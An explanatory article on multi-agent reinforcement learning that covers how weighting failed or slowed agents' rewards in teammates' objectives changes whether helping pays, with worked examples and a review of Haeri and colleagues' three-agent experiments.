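# Adding failed agents' rewards to working agents' rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

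## Learning in teams, and what happens when one agent fails

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs, often robot controllers, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The resulting teams usually depend on every member working. In *Collaborative Adaptation for Recovery from Unforeseen Malfunctions*, Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024) simulated what can happen when one member fails. Four robots on a grid have to collect four resources, and over thousands of practice rounds (episodes) they learn to divide the resources among themselves. At episode 5,000, one robot stops moving for good. Its share of the resources still has to be collected, but nothing in the other three robots' training has prepared them for this. One way to get them to respond is to change their rewards so that the stuck robot's gains and losses count partly as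 their own.

### The basic terms

An agent is whatever observes the environment and picks actions, here a single robot. At each time step, the agent sees all or part of the environment's state, acts, and receives a number called the reward. In the grid world, a robot gets +10 for reaching a resource. It also loses 1 per step for every resource still uncollected, except while it stands on a resource's location. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, the total reward over time.

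Later rewards usually count for less in that total. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

If one resource is left and a robot reaches it on its third step, the robot's rewards are −1, −1 and +10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ (chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy. After every step it moves the old estimate a little way, set by a step size $\alpha$, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

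$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,]$$

A deep Q-network is a neural network that computes these estimates when there are too many states for a table. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out about the others, so it explores by taking a random action with probability $\varepsilon$.

When several agents act at once, the next state and each agent's reward depend on all of their actions. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes whenever they learn. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) puts this problem, called non-stationarity, first among those the field faces.

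In a team, an own reward is what the environment gives one agent before agents share rewards, and a team reward is one number for the whole team. Agents with own rewards can end up in a social dilemma, where each does what is best for itself and the group does badly as a result. Du and colleagues give the example of a football manager who offers a large bonus to the first player on the opposing team to score an own goal.

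### Three ways to train a team

The simplest arrangement is a team of independent learners, in which each agent learns from its own rewards with its own algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) did this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using two deep Q-networks that each controlled a paddle in the video game Pong. The networks saw the same screen and had no other connection. The researchers kept the penalty for losing the ball at −1 and varied only the reward for getting it past the other player. The networks competed when that reward was +1 and learned to keep the ball in play when it was −1. Changing the rewards alone can therefore lead independent learners to cooperate, but an independent learner trains on another agent's reward only if a designer adds it.

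Value decomposition starts from a team reward instead. In Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, the method (VDN for short) gives each agent $i$ a network that computes a value from that agent's own observation history $h^i$ and action $a^i$, and adds these up into a value for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} \approx \sum_i \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

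Training adjusts the sum against the team reward and updates every agent's network. No agent receives its own reward, and nothing forces $\tilde{Q}_i$ to match any particular agent's reward. After training, the agents don't need a central controller, because each term depends on only one agent's action and the sum is highest when every agent picks the action with its own highest value. If the environment gives each agent a separate reward, as in the four-robot grid, the designer has to add the rewards together first. Ordinary VDN adds them with equal weights. The team reward doesn't show which agent's action earned it, which is the problem of credit assignment.

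The remaining arrangement uses centralised critics. Its best-known example is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), introduced by Lowe, Wu and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Each agent has an actor network, which turns the agent's own observation into an action, and a critic network, which is used only in training. The critic takes in all agents' observations and actions and estimates its own agent's return from that agent's reward, so agents can have different or even conflicting rewards. Including everyone's actions also deals with non-stationarity, because once the joint action is fixed, what happens next no longer depends on the policies that produced it. MADDPG is no longer widely used because newer methods often perform better, but *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*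 (2024) notes that the centralised critic has spread widely. Even when a critic's input shows that a teammate has broken down, the critic still estimates only its own agent's return, so this information does not by itself make helping worthwhile.

### Slowed, immobilised or removed

A failed agent has lost some or all of its ability to act but is still part of the task. Working agents keep all their abilities, and a working agent that acts for the failed agent is called a helper. The kind of failure determines whether help can affect any agent's reward.

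A slowed agent, such as a robot with a worn motor, still moves and earns reward, but more slowly. Other agents can raise its reward by leaving nearby resources for it or staying out of its way.

When an agent is immobilised, the environment still computes a reward for it, but that reward now depends entirely on the other agents. In the grid world, the stuck robot loses 1 per step for each uncollected resource until the others have collected them all. It can also still earn +10 if it is pushed onto a resource. A robot that moves into an idle neighbour pushes that neighbour one cell, so two working robots can together move the stuck one onto a resource. Reward sharing therefore has the most scope to help when the failed agent is immobilised. However, sharing requires the environment to give the failed agent its own reward, and some environments give only a team reward.

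A failed agent may instead drop out of the episode altogether, as when a robot's battery runs out. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) study this case in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. The removed agent no longer influences the environment, and it receives none of the rewards the group earns later. They ask how it can learn that its last actions (a self-sacrifice, for instance) were good for the team when the payoff arrives after it has gone.

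Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, consider a team of drones that collects data from ground sensors and can lose members. A lost drone gets the reward for its final step, and the training procedure then masks its observations, actions and rewards. Adding its reward to any drone's objective after that step would therefore have no effect. The surviving drones have to take over its unfinished work.

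In other malfunctions, an agent keeps its abilities but uses them wrongly. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, train teams against such faults by replacing one agent's actions with random or deliberately harmful ones. Findik and colleagues left noisy and adversarial agents to future work.

### Why a trained team recovers slowly

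According to *Collaborative Adaptation* (Findik, Robinette and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop paper from the same laboratory, standard methods recover from malfunctions "slowly – if at all" once a team has settled on a way of cooperating. This poor recovery has several causes.

One reason is that the agents are exploring little by the time one fails. In the Pong experiments, Tampuu and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first million steps and then held it there, which is a common kind of schedule. Suppose a rescue takes two particular moves, by two different robots in succession, and the old policies would choose neither. A grid-world robot has five actions, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ each robot makes the required move with probability 0.05/5, or 1 in 100, and the pair of moves comes up roughly once in 10,000 opportunities. With fully random actions,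 it would come up about once in 25. Findik and colleagues increased exploration again after the failure for every method they compared on the grid, but their VDN teams still learned to help in only some of the runs, so lack of exploration cannot be the whole explanation.

The old joint behaviour has also stopped working, and the agents' value estimates do not yet reflect that. Mguni and colleagues point out that most successful methods assume agents reliably carry out the policies they learned. Each agent can then act on expectations about teammates it may not even see, and those expectations fail along with the teammate. The grid-world robots had a further handicap. Their networks trained on random samples from a memory of up to 50,000 past steps, and directly after the breakdown nearly everything in that memory came from a team of four working robots. Until new experience had displaced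 it, part of every update would have taught the networks about a team that no longer existed. (This is an inference from the set-up; the experiment did not measure it.)

In the drone study, Lamenza and colleagues trained one policy on teams of exactly five drones and another on teams of one to eight, with no failures in either case. They then started both with five drones and let drones drop out at increasing rates. The success rate of the fixed-size policy fell sharply, while that of the varied-size policy stayed high. In a wider test over all starting sizes, the varied-size policy completed 99.60% of missions with no failures and 99.66% with frequent failures, and adding failures to the training brought no consistent gain. Each figure comes from a single training run. The drones also did not learn after a loss, so the study does not show how fast a team relearns. Still, it suggests that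 when agents are removed, much of the damage comes from having trained with only one team size.

The networks may also have become harder to change. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) tested value-decomposition methods on a sequence of simulated battles in which the types of fighters on both sides changed on a schedule. The agents got progressively worse at adapting, and the study traces this to neurons whose weights had grown so large that further updates barely altered them. *MEAL* (2025) also found this loss of plasticity in independent learners that repeated a ten-task sequence, but it was notably smaller than earlier studies had reported. Agents in both experiments went through many task changes. A single breakdown is a milder disturbance, so loss of plasticity is probably a secondary cause.

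The remaining problem is that neither independent learning nor VDN has an objective that singles out the failed agent. An independent learner earns nothing for pushing the stuck robot one cell. It gains only if the stuck robot ends up on a resource, which ends everyone's penalty for that resource, and it could have walked there itself and collected the +10. Under VDN, the team sum already includes the stuck robot's reward, at the same weight as everyone else's. The team earns +10 whether the others help the stuck robot to a resource or another robot takes that resource, and the two plans differ only in the penalties that build up along the way. Findik and colleagues argue that when several strategies offer the same total, chance events during exploration determine which one the team learns. In *Advances in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the laboratory's work, Azadeh (2024)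 complains more generally that methods with centralised training give no control over which strategy emerges.

The proposal is to add the failed agent's reward to the working agents' objectives, or to give it more weight if it is already included. The idea behind this predates its use for breakdowns. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains reward sharing as a way to make each agent consider how its actions affect others. Using it for breakdowns also requires knowing when an agent has failed and which one, and Findik and colleagues assume a detector that provides both.

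Adding failed agents' rewards to working agents' rewards may lead the working agents to optimise something other than their own task, because training reinforces whatever raises the combined reward, whether or not it is useful. A mild form of this problem occurred in the cooperative version of Pong, where the two paddles were penalised for every lost ball and rewarded for nothing else. They learned to keep long rallies going, but also to delay serving, because they could not lose a ball that was not in play.

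## How other agents' rewards are added, and when the sum makes helping pay

Whether a working agent gains anything by helping depends on how much the other agent's reward counts in its training objective compared with its own. Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022), in *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call the combined number an agent trains on its relational reward. The simplest way to compute it is a weighted sum:

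$$\bar r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is agent $j$'s own reward, $N$ is the number of agents, and the weight $w_{ij}$ sets how much agent $j$'s reward counts for agent $i$. The environment and the agents' own rewards stay the same. Only the reward passed to the learning algorithm changes, so the method works with most algorithms. Haeri and colleagues used MADDPG, training each critic on $\bar r_i$ instead of $r_i$.

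### The weight matrix and where it came from

The weights form a matrix with one row per agent. Suppose agent 3 of a three-agent team has failed and each working agent counts its reward at half weight:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the agents' own rewards in some step are 2, 1 and −4, agent 1 trains on 2 − 2 = 0, agent 2 on 1 − 2 = −1, and agent 3, the failed agent, on −4. Each row gives one agent's objective. Each column shows which agents count a given agent's reward, and its sum is that agent's column weight. Here the column weight is 2 for the failed agent and 1 for the others.

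With the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), each agent is self-interested and trains only on its own reward. With ones everywhere, every agent trains on the sum of all agents' own rewards, so they have a common objective. The matrix need not be symmetric, and an agent with a zero on the diagonal ignores its own reward. Haeri and colleagues allow any real number as a weight, and a negative weight would reward an agent for another's losses.

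Simpler versions of this idea are much older. Miyazaki and Kobayashi (1999), in *Rationality of Reward Sharing in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a direct reward $R$ to the agent that earned it and an indirect reward $\mu R$ to every other agent, which amounts to a matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $\mu$ everywhere else. (A journal version followed in 2001.) They studied profit sharing, an older learning method that reinforces the whole chain of decisions leading up to a reward, and asked how large $\mu$ can be before the agents may settle on behaviour that earns nothing:

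$$\mu < \frac{M-1}{M^{W}\left(1-(1/M)^{W_0}\right)(n-1)L}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of agents, $M$ is the largest number of rules that compete in any one situation, and $L$ is the largest number of those that are rational. $W$ and $W_0$ are the longest episodes for agents receiving direct and indirect rewards. With four agents, $M = 2$ and $L = 1$, $\mu$ has to stay below 1/21, or about 5%, if episodes last at most three steps, and below 1/93 if they last at most five. The bound is specific to profit sharing, so it doesn't limit the weights in Q-learning. It addresses the risk that agents learn from rewards they did nothing to earn, which also exists beyond profit sharing.

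Ohta (2003), in *Direct Reward and Indirect Reward in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared direct and indirect reward in simulated football, where players learned where to stand. One team's players got a direct reward for kicking the ball themselves, and the other's got an indirect reward for seeing a teammate kick it. The second team learned much more slowly but ended up scoring about as often. Its players moved in a cluster, while the first team's spread out. Ohta suggested mixing the two rewards, starting with mostly direct reward.

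*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduced the modern two-agent form, in which a prosocial agent trains on $(1-\alpha)$ times its own reward plus $\alpha$ times its partner's. Haeri and colleagues extended this to a full matrix of weights, in which each pair of agents can have a different weight in each direction.

### When helping pays

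Suppose agent $i$ can give up an amount $b$ of its own return to raise agent $j$'s return by $g$, and nobody else is affected. Its relational return changes by $w_{ij}\,g - w_{ii}\,b$, so helping pays when

$$w_{ij}\,g > w_{ii}\,b$$

For example, the grid world from the previous section might have one resource left, with the stuck robot in the cell next to it and a working robot directly behind the stuck one. A single push moves the stuck robot onto the resource, which earns the stuck robot +10 and the working robot nothing. The working robot could instead walk around and take the resource itself in four moves. It would then earn −1 − 1 − 1 + 10 = 7, and the stuck robot would lose 3 while it waited. Pushing therefore lowers the working robot's reward by 7 and raises the stuck robot's by 13 (ignoring discounting), so a self-interested robot walks around. If the working robot weights its own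 reward by 1, pushing gives the larger weighted sum once its weight on the stuck robot's reward exceeds 7/13, or about 0.54.

With more agents, the helper multiplies each teammate's change in reward by its weight on that teammate, then adds the results. If the other two robots in the grid world are also losing 1 per step, the push saves each of them 3. A helper with the same weight $w$ on all three teammates does better by pushing when $13w + 6w > 7$, so the threshold falls to about 0.37.

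For an agent that learns separately, the best policy depends only on the ratio of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by 10 scales the agent's reward but doesn't change its best policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer's weights of $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ are therefore equivalent to a weight of 1 on the agent's own reward and $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ on its partner's.

If the weight on the other agent is no larger than the self-weight, an agent gains from helping only when $g$ is greater than $b$, so every act of help raises the two agents' total. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping $\alpha$ at or below 0.5 for this reason. With a larger weight on the other agent, help can lower the total. For example, an agent with self-weight 0.3 and weight 0.7 on its partner will give up 2 to bring the partner 1, because 0.7 × 1 is more than 0.3 × 2, and the pair's total falls by 1.

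Since $b$ and $g$ are differences in return, they also depend on when rewards arrive. Helping usually reduces reward at first and increases it later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now is worth only 3.5, and at a weight of 0.5 it justifies an immediate sacrifice of no more than about 1.7. With 0.99, the discount factor Haeri and colleagues used, the same reward is worth 9.0 and justifies a sacrifice of 4.5. A weight large enough to make a quick rescue worthwhile can therefore be too small when the rescue takes longer.

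Some rescues need two helpers. Suppose each helper loses 2 reward, and the failed agent gains 10 if both take part and nothing if only one does. If a helper gives its own reward weight 1 and the failed agent's reward weight $w$, and expects its colleague to take part with probability $p$, helping raises its expected weighted sum when $p \times w \times 10 > 2$. The colleague must be more than 40% likely to take part at $w = 0.5$, and more than 20% likely at $w = 1$. Helping alone lowers the sum by 2 at any $w$, because the failed agent gains nothing.

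This is close to the Stag Hunt, which Peysakhovich and Lerer studied. Two players can each hunt a stag, which gives a high reward only if both do it, or safely gather food alone. Learners often settle on gathering, because a little doubt about the partner can make hunting worse on average. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's $\alpha$ widens the range of starting beliefs from which a pair ends up hunting together. In their simulations of the basic game, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. Coordination was harder in a larger group. When five players chose how much effort to put in and the lowest effort set everyone's payoff, they coordinated poorly even if all of them were prosocial. Sharing rewards can therefore make a joint rescue worthwhile, but a larger team may still not attempt it.

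### The prisoner's dilemma with shared rewards

When each agent can help the other, the weights can change what kind of game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Give both players a self-weight of 1 and a weight of $w$ on the other. Each player's relational reward is then:

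| Player's own move | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 + 3w$ | $5w$ |
| Defect | $5$ | $1 + w$ |

Against a defector, cooperating is better when $5w > 1 + w$, or $w > 1/4$. Against a cooperator, it is better when $3 + 3w > 5$, or $w > 2/3$. The helping condition gives the same thresholds. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own reward by 2 and raises the other player's by 3.

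Below 1/4, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and defecting is always better. Above 2/3, cooperating is always better. In between, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, which makes the game a form of Chicken. (In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight if the other swerves but to swerve if the other goes straight.) In each of the two stable outcomes, one player cooperates and the other defects, and the pair earns 5 in total, compared with 2 when both defect and 6 when both cooperate.

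The payoffs don't determine which player will be the cooperator, so for two identical learners it depends on chance events in training. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, cooperating with probability $(4w-1)/(1+w)$, which is two thirds at $w = 0.5$. This equilibrium is unstable because if one player cooperates slightly more often, the other does better by defecting. A designer who picks an intermediate weight to get moderate cooperation may therefore get a team in which one agent does all the helping.

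The weights can also be one-sided, with only one player counting the other's reward. The selfish player then always defects. Once $w$ passes 1/4, the other player cooperates anyway and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in this way. When the partner is a robot that can't move, the designer wants one-sided help, but a slowed robot that still learns could come to rely on help with work it can do itself.

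### Adding and dividing

The weighted sum copies rewards. In a four-robot team with ones everywhere in the matrix, one robot's +10 appears in all four objectives, so the team's relational rewards add up to 40. Penalties are copied in the same way. Copying also reduces the share of each agent's own reward in its objective, to a quarter of the total weight in this team and a twentieth in a team of twenty. Peysakhovich and Lerer faced this problem when they moved from two players to five. They combined each prosocial player's reward with the group average because, with the group sum, a player in a large group would in effect ignore its own reward.

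Rewards can also be divided. In Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, each agent splits its own reward into fractions that sum to 1, keeps one fraction and gives the rest to its neighbours. In terms of the matrix, every column sums to 1. (Yi and colleagues write the two indices in the opposite order.) The total then stays the same:

$$\sum_i \bar r_i = \sum_j r_j \sum_i w_{ij} = \sum_j r_j$$

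Dividing rewards among agents can still change which behavior earns an agent the most. Yi and colleagues tested this in a corridor with one goal in the middle and one at each end. Two agents start on either side of the middle, reaching a goal earns 1, each move subtracts 0.01, and the game ends once either agent reaches a goal. Self-interested agents both raced for the middle goal, which only one could win, and averaged about 0.5. When the agents learned what fraction of their rewards to share, one at first gave its whole reward to the other. That removed the incentive to race, and both agents went to the end goals, where each can earn nearly 1.

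Dividing a failed agent's reward among its helpers weakens each helper's incentive to help. Suppose a stuck robot gives its whole reward to three helpers in equal parts. Each helper then has a weight of 1/3 on the robot's reward, and a helper that keeps all of its own reward gains from helping only if $g$ is more than three times $b$. With more helpers, $g$ must be even larger. The threshold is lower if the helpers also give away part of their own rewards. If each keeps only half, $g$ needs to be only more than 1.5 times $b$. When rewards are copied instead of divided, every helper can have a weight of 1 on the stuck robot's reward, however many helpers there are.

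Dividing rewards causes another problem when an agent is only slowed. The agent still has useful actions to learn, but its own objective no longer includes the reward it gives away. An immobilised agent loses nothing this way, since its actions have no effect.

### One learner for the whole team

So far, each agent has maximised its own relational reward. Findik and colleagues combined the weights with VDN, which trains all agents on one team reward. In Findik and colleagues' work on malfunctions, that team reward is the sum of all the relational rewards:

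$$r_{\text{team}} = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j = \sum_j c_j\, r_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_i w_{ij}$$

The second form regroups the terms of the first. Only the column weights $c_j$ affect training, so it doesn't matter which agent holds which weight. Findik and colleagues give an example with two agents and the weights $w_{11} = 0.3$, $w_{12} = 0.7$ and $w_{22} = 1$. Agent 1's relational reward is $0.3r_1 + 0.7r_2$, agent 2's is $r_2$, and the team reward is $0.3r_1 + 1.7r_2$. Setting $w_{12} = 1$ and $w_{22} = 0.7$ would give the same team reward, and so would setting $w_{11} = 0$ and having agent 2 count agent 1's reward at 0.3.

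This changes when helping is worthwhile. As a separate learner, agent 1 in this example would give up at most 2.3 of its own reward to bring agent 2 a gain of 1 (0.7 divided by 0.3). Under the team reward, it would give up as much as 5.7 (1.7 divided by 0.3), because agent 2's weight on itself also counts. Agent 2 has no weight on agent 1, so it would never help agent 1 as a separate learner, but under the team reward it does so whenever agent 1 gains more than 5.7 times what agent 2 loses.

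Findik, Robinette and colleagues (2023) give a milder example in *Guiding Learning in Multi-Agent Systems using Relational Networks*. Both self-weights are 1 and agent 1 has a weight of 0.5 on agent 2, so the team reward is $r_1 + 1.5r_2$. They expect such a network to lead agent 1 either to help agent 2 or to sacrifice its own reward entirely. If agent 1 learned separately with these weights, it would accept a loss only if agent 2 gained at least twice as much. Under the team reward, however, agent 1 may give up 1.4 to bring agent 2 only 1, which lowers their unweighted total. A VDN team can therefore accept a lower total even when every off-diagonal weight is at or below the self-weights.

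The regrouped sum also explains why, as Findik and colleagues point out, their method with a self-interest (identity) matrix learns the same policy as ordinary VDN, even though VDN is a method for cooperation. The weights matter only if they differ between columns. The identity matrix has column weights of 1, so it gives the plain team total. An all-ones matrix multiplies that total by the number of agents, which doesn't change the best policy. Any scheme that divides rewards into fractions also has column weights of 1, so it would make no difference to a VDN team.

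Even a small imbalance in the weights can decide between plans that would otherwise tie. In *Influence of Team Interactions on Multi-Robot Cooperation* (Findik, Osooli and colleagues, 2023), robots crossed a narrow passage one at a time to reach goals on the far side. Each robot earned 5 at its goal and lost 0.1 for every step spent elsewhere. If two robots have equally long routes, the unweighted total is the same whichever crosses first. If one of them has a column weight of 1.5, each step it waits lowers the team reward by 0.15 instead of 0.1, so the best plan lets it go first. This arithmetic is a simplified illustration, but it fits the researchers' finding that changing the weights could steer teams of two to four robots towards particular ways of crossing, both in simulation and with physical robots.

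Both papers distinguish their method from reward sharing, on the grounds that each agent still gets its own reward from the environment and only its contribution to the team reward changes. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because in both approaches the weights determine which agents' gains training reinforces.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Haeri and colleagues tried the weighted sum but got much better results by multiplying the rewards, each raised to the power of its weight:

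$$\bar r_i = \prod_{j=1}^{N} r_j^{\,w_{ij}}$$

They used this weighted product in their experiments with one slow agent in a team of three. They chose it because a single reward close to zero pulls the whole product down, so an agent can't make up for a struggling teammate by doing better itself.

Suppose the agents' own rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and all weights are 1. The product is 0.081. Raising the last reward by 0.1 doubles the product to 0.162, while raising the first by 0.1 increases it by only a ninth, to 0.09. Both changes would increase the weighted sum by the same amount.

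In effect, the product measures gains and losses as proportions. For small changes, helping pays when

$$\frac{w_{ij}\,g}{r_j} > \frac{w_{ii}\,b}{r_i}$$

With equal weights, an agent at 0.9 that maximises the product will give up almost nine times as much reward as it adds to an agent at 0.1. In the example, it could drop from 0.9 to 0.6 to lift the weakest agent from 0.1 to 0.2. The product would rise from 0.081 to 0.108, but the team's total would fall by 0.2, so an agent maximising an equal-weight sum would not make this trade. The product therefore favours the weakest agent without anyone having to identify it or raise its weight.

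Haeri and colleagues note that the rule assumes positive rewards. With negative rewards, it can reverse the incentives. If two agents each lose 3, their product is +9, which is higher than the +4 they would get if each gained 2. If one agent is at −1 and the other improves from 2 to 3, the product falls from −2 to −3. Raising a negative reward to a fractional weight may also not give a real number. The grid world has step penalties, so it could not use the rule without changing its rewards.

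Zeros are a more serious problem for teams with a failed agent. In Haeri and colleagues' task, each agent has to reach one of three landmarks, and its own reward is exactly zero until it comes within a distance of 0.2, where the reward jumps to about 0.67. While the slow agent is farther away than that, every agent with a positive weight on the slow agent gets a relational reward of zero, so it can't tell from that reward whether it is getting better at reaching its own landmark or has pushed the slow agent nearer to one. Lowering the weight doesn't help, because zero raised to the power 0.01 is still zero. Training then depends on the slow agent sometimes starting near a landmark or ending up there by chance. If an immobilised agent never got there, the relational rewards of agents with a positive weight on it would stay at zero.

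There are rules between the sum and the product. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, borrow a family of them from economics:

$$u_i = \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ this is the weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, it approaches the weighted product as $\rho$ approaches 0, and the smallest reward in the group as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. (Wei and colleagues describe $\rho = 0$ as the setting that ignores inequality, but in this formula that setting is $\rho = 1$.) With rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.5 each, the sum gives 0.5, $\rho = 0.5$ gives 0.4 and the product gives 0.3. If the second agent is stuck at zero, the three values are 0.45, 0.225 and 0. A value of $\rho$ between 0 and 1 would therefore favour the weaker agent but still reflect the other agent's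 reward when the weaker one earns nothing.

Wei and colleagues also apply the formula to returns rather than single-step rewards, because agents may earn rewards at different times. The product of single-step rewards would be zero whenever one agent received a reward and another didn't.

To handle negative numbers, they compute gains and losses separately and subtract the result for losses from the result for gains. The rule favours equality when agents gain, but this method makes it favour inequality when they lose. With $\rho = 0.5$ and equal weights of 0.5, the value is −1 if two agents each lose 1, but rises to −0.5 if one loses 2 and the other nothing. In a task with mostly penalties, such a rule would favour leaving all the losses with one agent, and a failed agent is the least able to avoid them.

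## What fixed weights did when one of three agents was slow

Haeri and colleagues trained a team of three simulated agents, one of them slow, with six different weight matrices. When the two fast agents trained only on their own rewards, they sometimes pushed the slow agent away from a landmark it could have used. When their objectives also included the slow agent's reward, they learned to push it towards a landmark.

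### The task

The agents are solid, elastic bodies on a flat surface with three landmarks, and any agent can use any landmark. The landmarks never move, but the agents start each episode in random positions. Haeri and colleagues slowed agent 3 by limiting its possible actions, so it may not reach a landmark before the episode ends. Each agent's own reward at every step depends on $d_i$, its distance to the closest landmark:

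$$r_i=\begin{cases}e^{-d_i^2/0.1} & \text{if } d_i<0.2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The reward is highest at the centre of a landmark, where it is 1 per step. An agent that arrives sooner collects reward for more steps, so a helper loses reward mainly by spending time away from a landmark.

This differs from the standard task with the same layout, called simple spread. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes a version in which all agents receive one team reward for covering the landmarks and lose some of it with each collision. Haeri and colleagues' formula has no collision penalty, so an agent doesn't lose reward merely for pushing a teammate. The formula also doesn't reduce an agent's reward when another agent is at the same landmark.

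For each matrix, the researchers trained the agents for 500,000 episodes, using MADDPG with relational rewards from the weighted product. They then ran 5,000 test episodes with the trained policies and averaged the rewards. The paper charts these averages and describes which were higher or lower, but does not include a table of values.

### The six weight patterns

All the weights were 0 or 1. A weight of 0 takes an agent's reward out of the product, because any number to the power of 0 counts as 1. Each agent therefore trained on one of these simple products:

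| Pattern | Name in the paper | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Survivalist | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |
| Everyone counts everyone | Communitarian | $r_1 r_2 r_3$ | $r_1 r_2 r_3$ | $r_1 r_2 r_3$ |
| Hierarchical | Authoritarian | $r_1 r_3$ | $r_2 r_3$ | $r_3$ |
| Hierarchical, no self-weight | Collapsed authoritarian | $r_3$ | $r_3$ | $r_3$ |
| Cyclic | Tribal | $r_1 r_2$ | $r_2 r_3$ | $r_3 r_1$ |
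| Cyclic, no self-weight | Collapsed tribal | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_1$ |

### Self-interested agents

With no sharing, agents 1 and 2 easily learned to reach landmarks, and agent 3 earned far less. Agent 3 lost some of the reward it had collected by chance early in training, because the other two learned to push it away from a nearby landmark when that benefited them.

The reward formula has no term for pushing. Pushing still raised a fast agent's reward, probably because the reward is highest at the centre of a landmark and two solid bodies can't both occupy it. A fast agent that finds the slow one there can get more reward by pushing it away than by stopping beside it.

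This makes the self-interested team a low baseline for agent 3. Agent 3 would have done better if its teammates had left it alone, so some of its gain under the other patterns may come from the fast agents no longer pushing it away. The study has no condition that separates this effect from active help.

### Everyone counts everyone

When all the weights were 1, the three agents earned similar individual rewards. The slow agent earned more than it had when the agents were self-interested, but agents 1 and 2 earned less.

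In one test episode illustrated in the paper, agent 2 pushed agent 3 close to a landmark and then left for another. Agent 3 went the rest of the way itself, while agent 1 kept clear of the others. In a short 2021 account of the same experiment, Haeri wrote that the agents learned to divide the landmarks according to their starting positions and abilities.

The product gives agent 2 a strong reason to help agent 3 first. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, a fast agent needs 5 steps to reach a landmark, and agent 3, the slow one, needs 18. For simplicity, suppose each agent earns 1 per step after arriving, without discounting. If nobody helps, all three are at landmarks together for only the last 2 steps, so the product sums to 2 over the episode. If agent 2 pushes agent 3 part of the way and both arrive after 12 steps, it sums to 8. Agent 2 loses nothing by arriving later than it could have,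 because the product is zero until agent 3 arrives.

With an equal-weight sum, helping would lower the total reward in this made-up episode. Without help, the three agents earn 15 + 15 + 2 = 32. With help, they earn 15 + 8 + 8 = 31, since agent 2 loses 7 steps of reward and agent 3 gains only 6. A weight of 1 therefore makes helping worthwhile under the product but not under the sum. Haeri and colleagues give no results for the sum, so their findings don't show what a weight of 1 would do in a team that adds rewards.

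### A hierarchy with the slow agent at the top

In the hierarchical pattern, agents 1 and 2 each weighted their own reward and agent 3's equally, while agent 3, which the paper calls "the monarch", counted only its own. One or both of the fast agents helped agent 3 to a landmark before going to other landmarks. The paper's discussion doesn't compare the agents' own rewards for this pattern.

This pattern is closest to the usual proposal for breakdowns. In the example above, agent 2's product $r_2 r_3$ also rises from 2 to 8 if agent 2 helps, so even without any weight on agent 1's reward, it has as much reason to help as when every agent counts all three rewards.

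According to the paper's conclusion, fast agents also do not help a slow agent that is lower in the hierarchy. This would follow from the weights, because the agents above it wouldn't count its reward. However, the slow agent was at the top of both hierarchies in the study, so no experiment tested this. If it is right, a fixed hierarchy would protect only the agents that the designer had placed high enough before anything went wrong.

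### A cycle

In the cyclic pattern, each agent counted its own reward and one other agent's. Agent 1 counted agent 2's, agent 2 counted agent 3's, and agent 3 counted agent 1's. The three agents' own rewards ended up comparable, as did their relational rewards.

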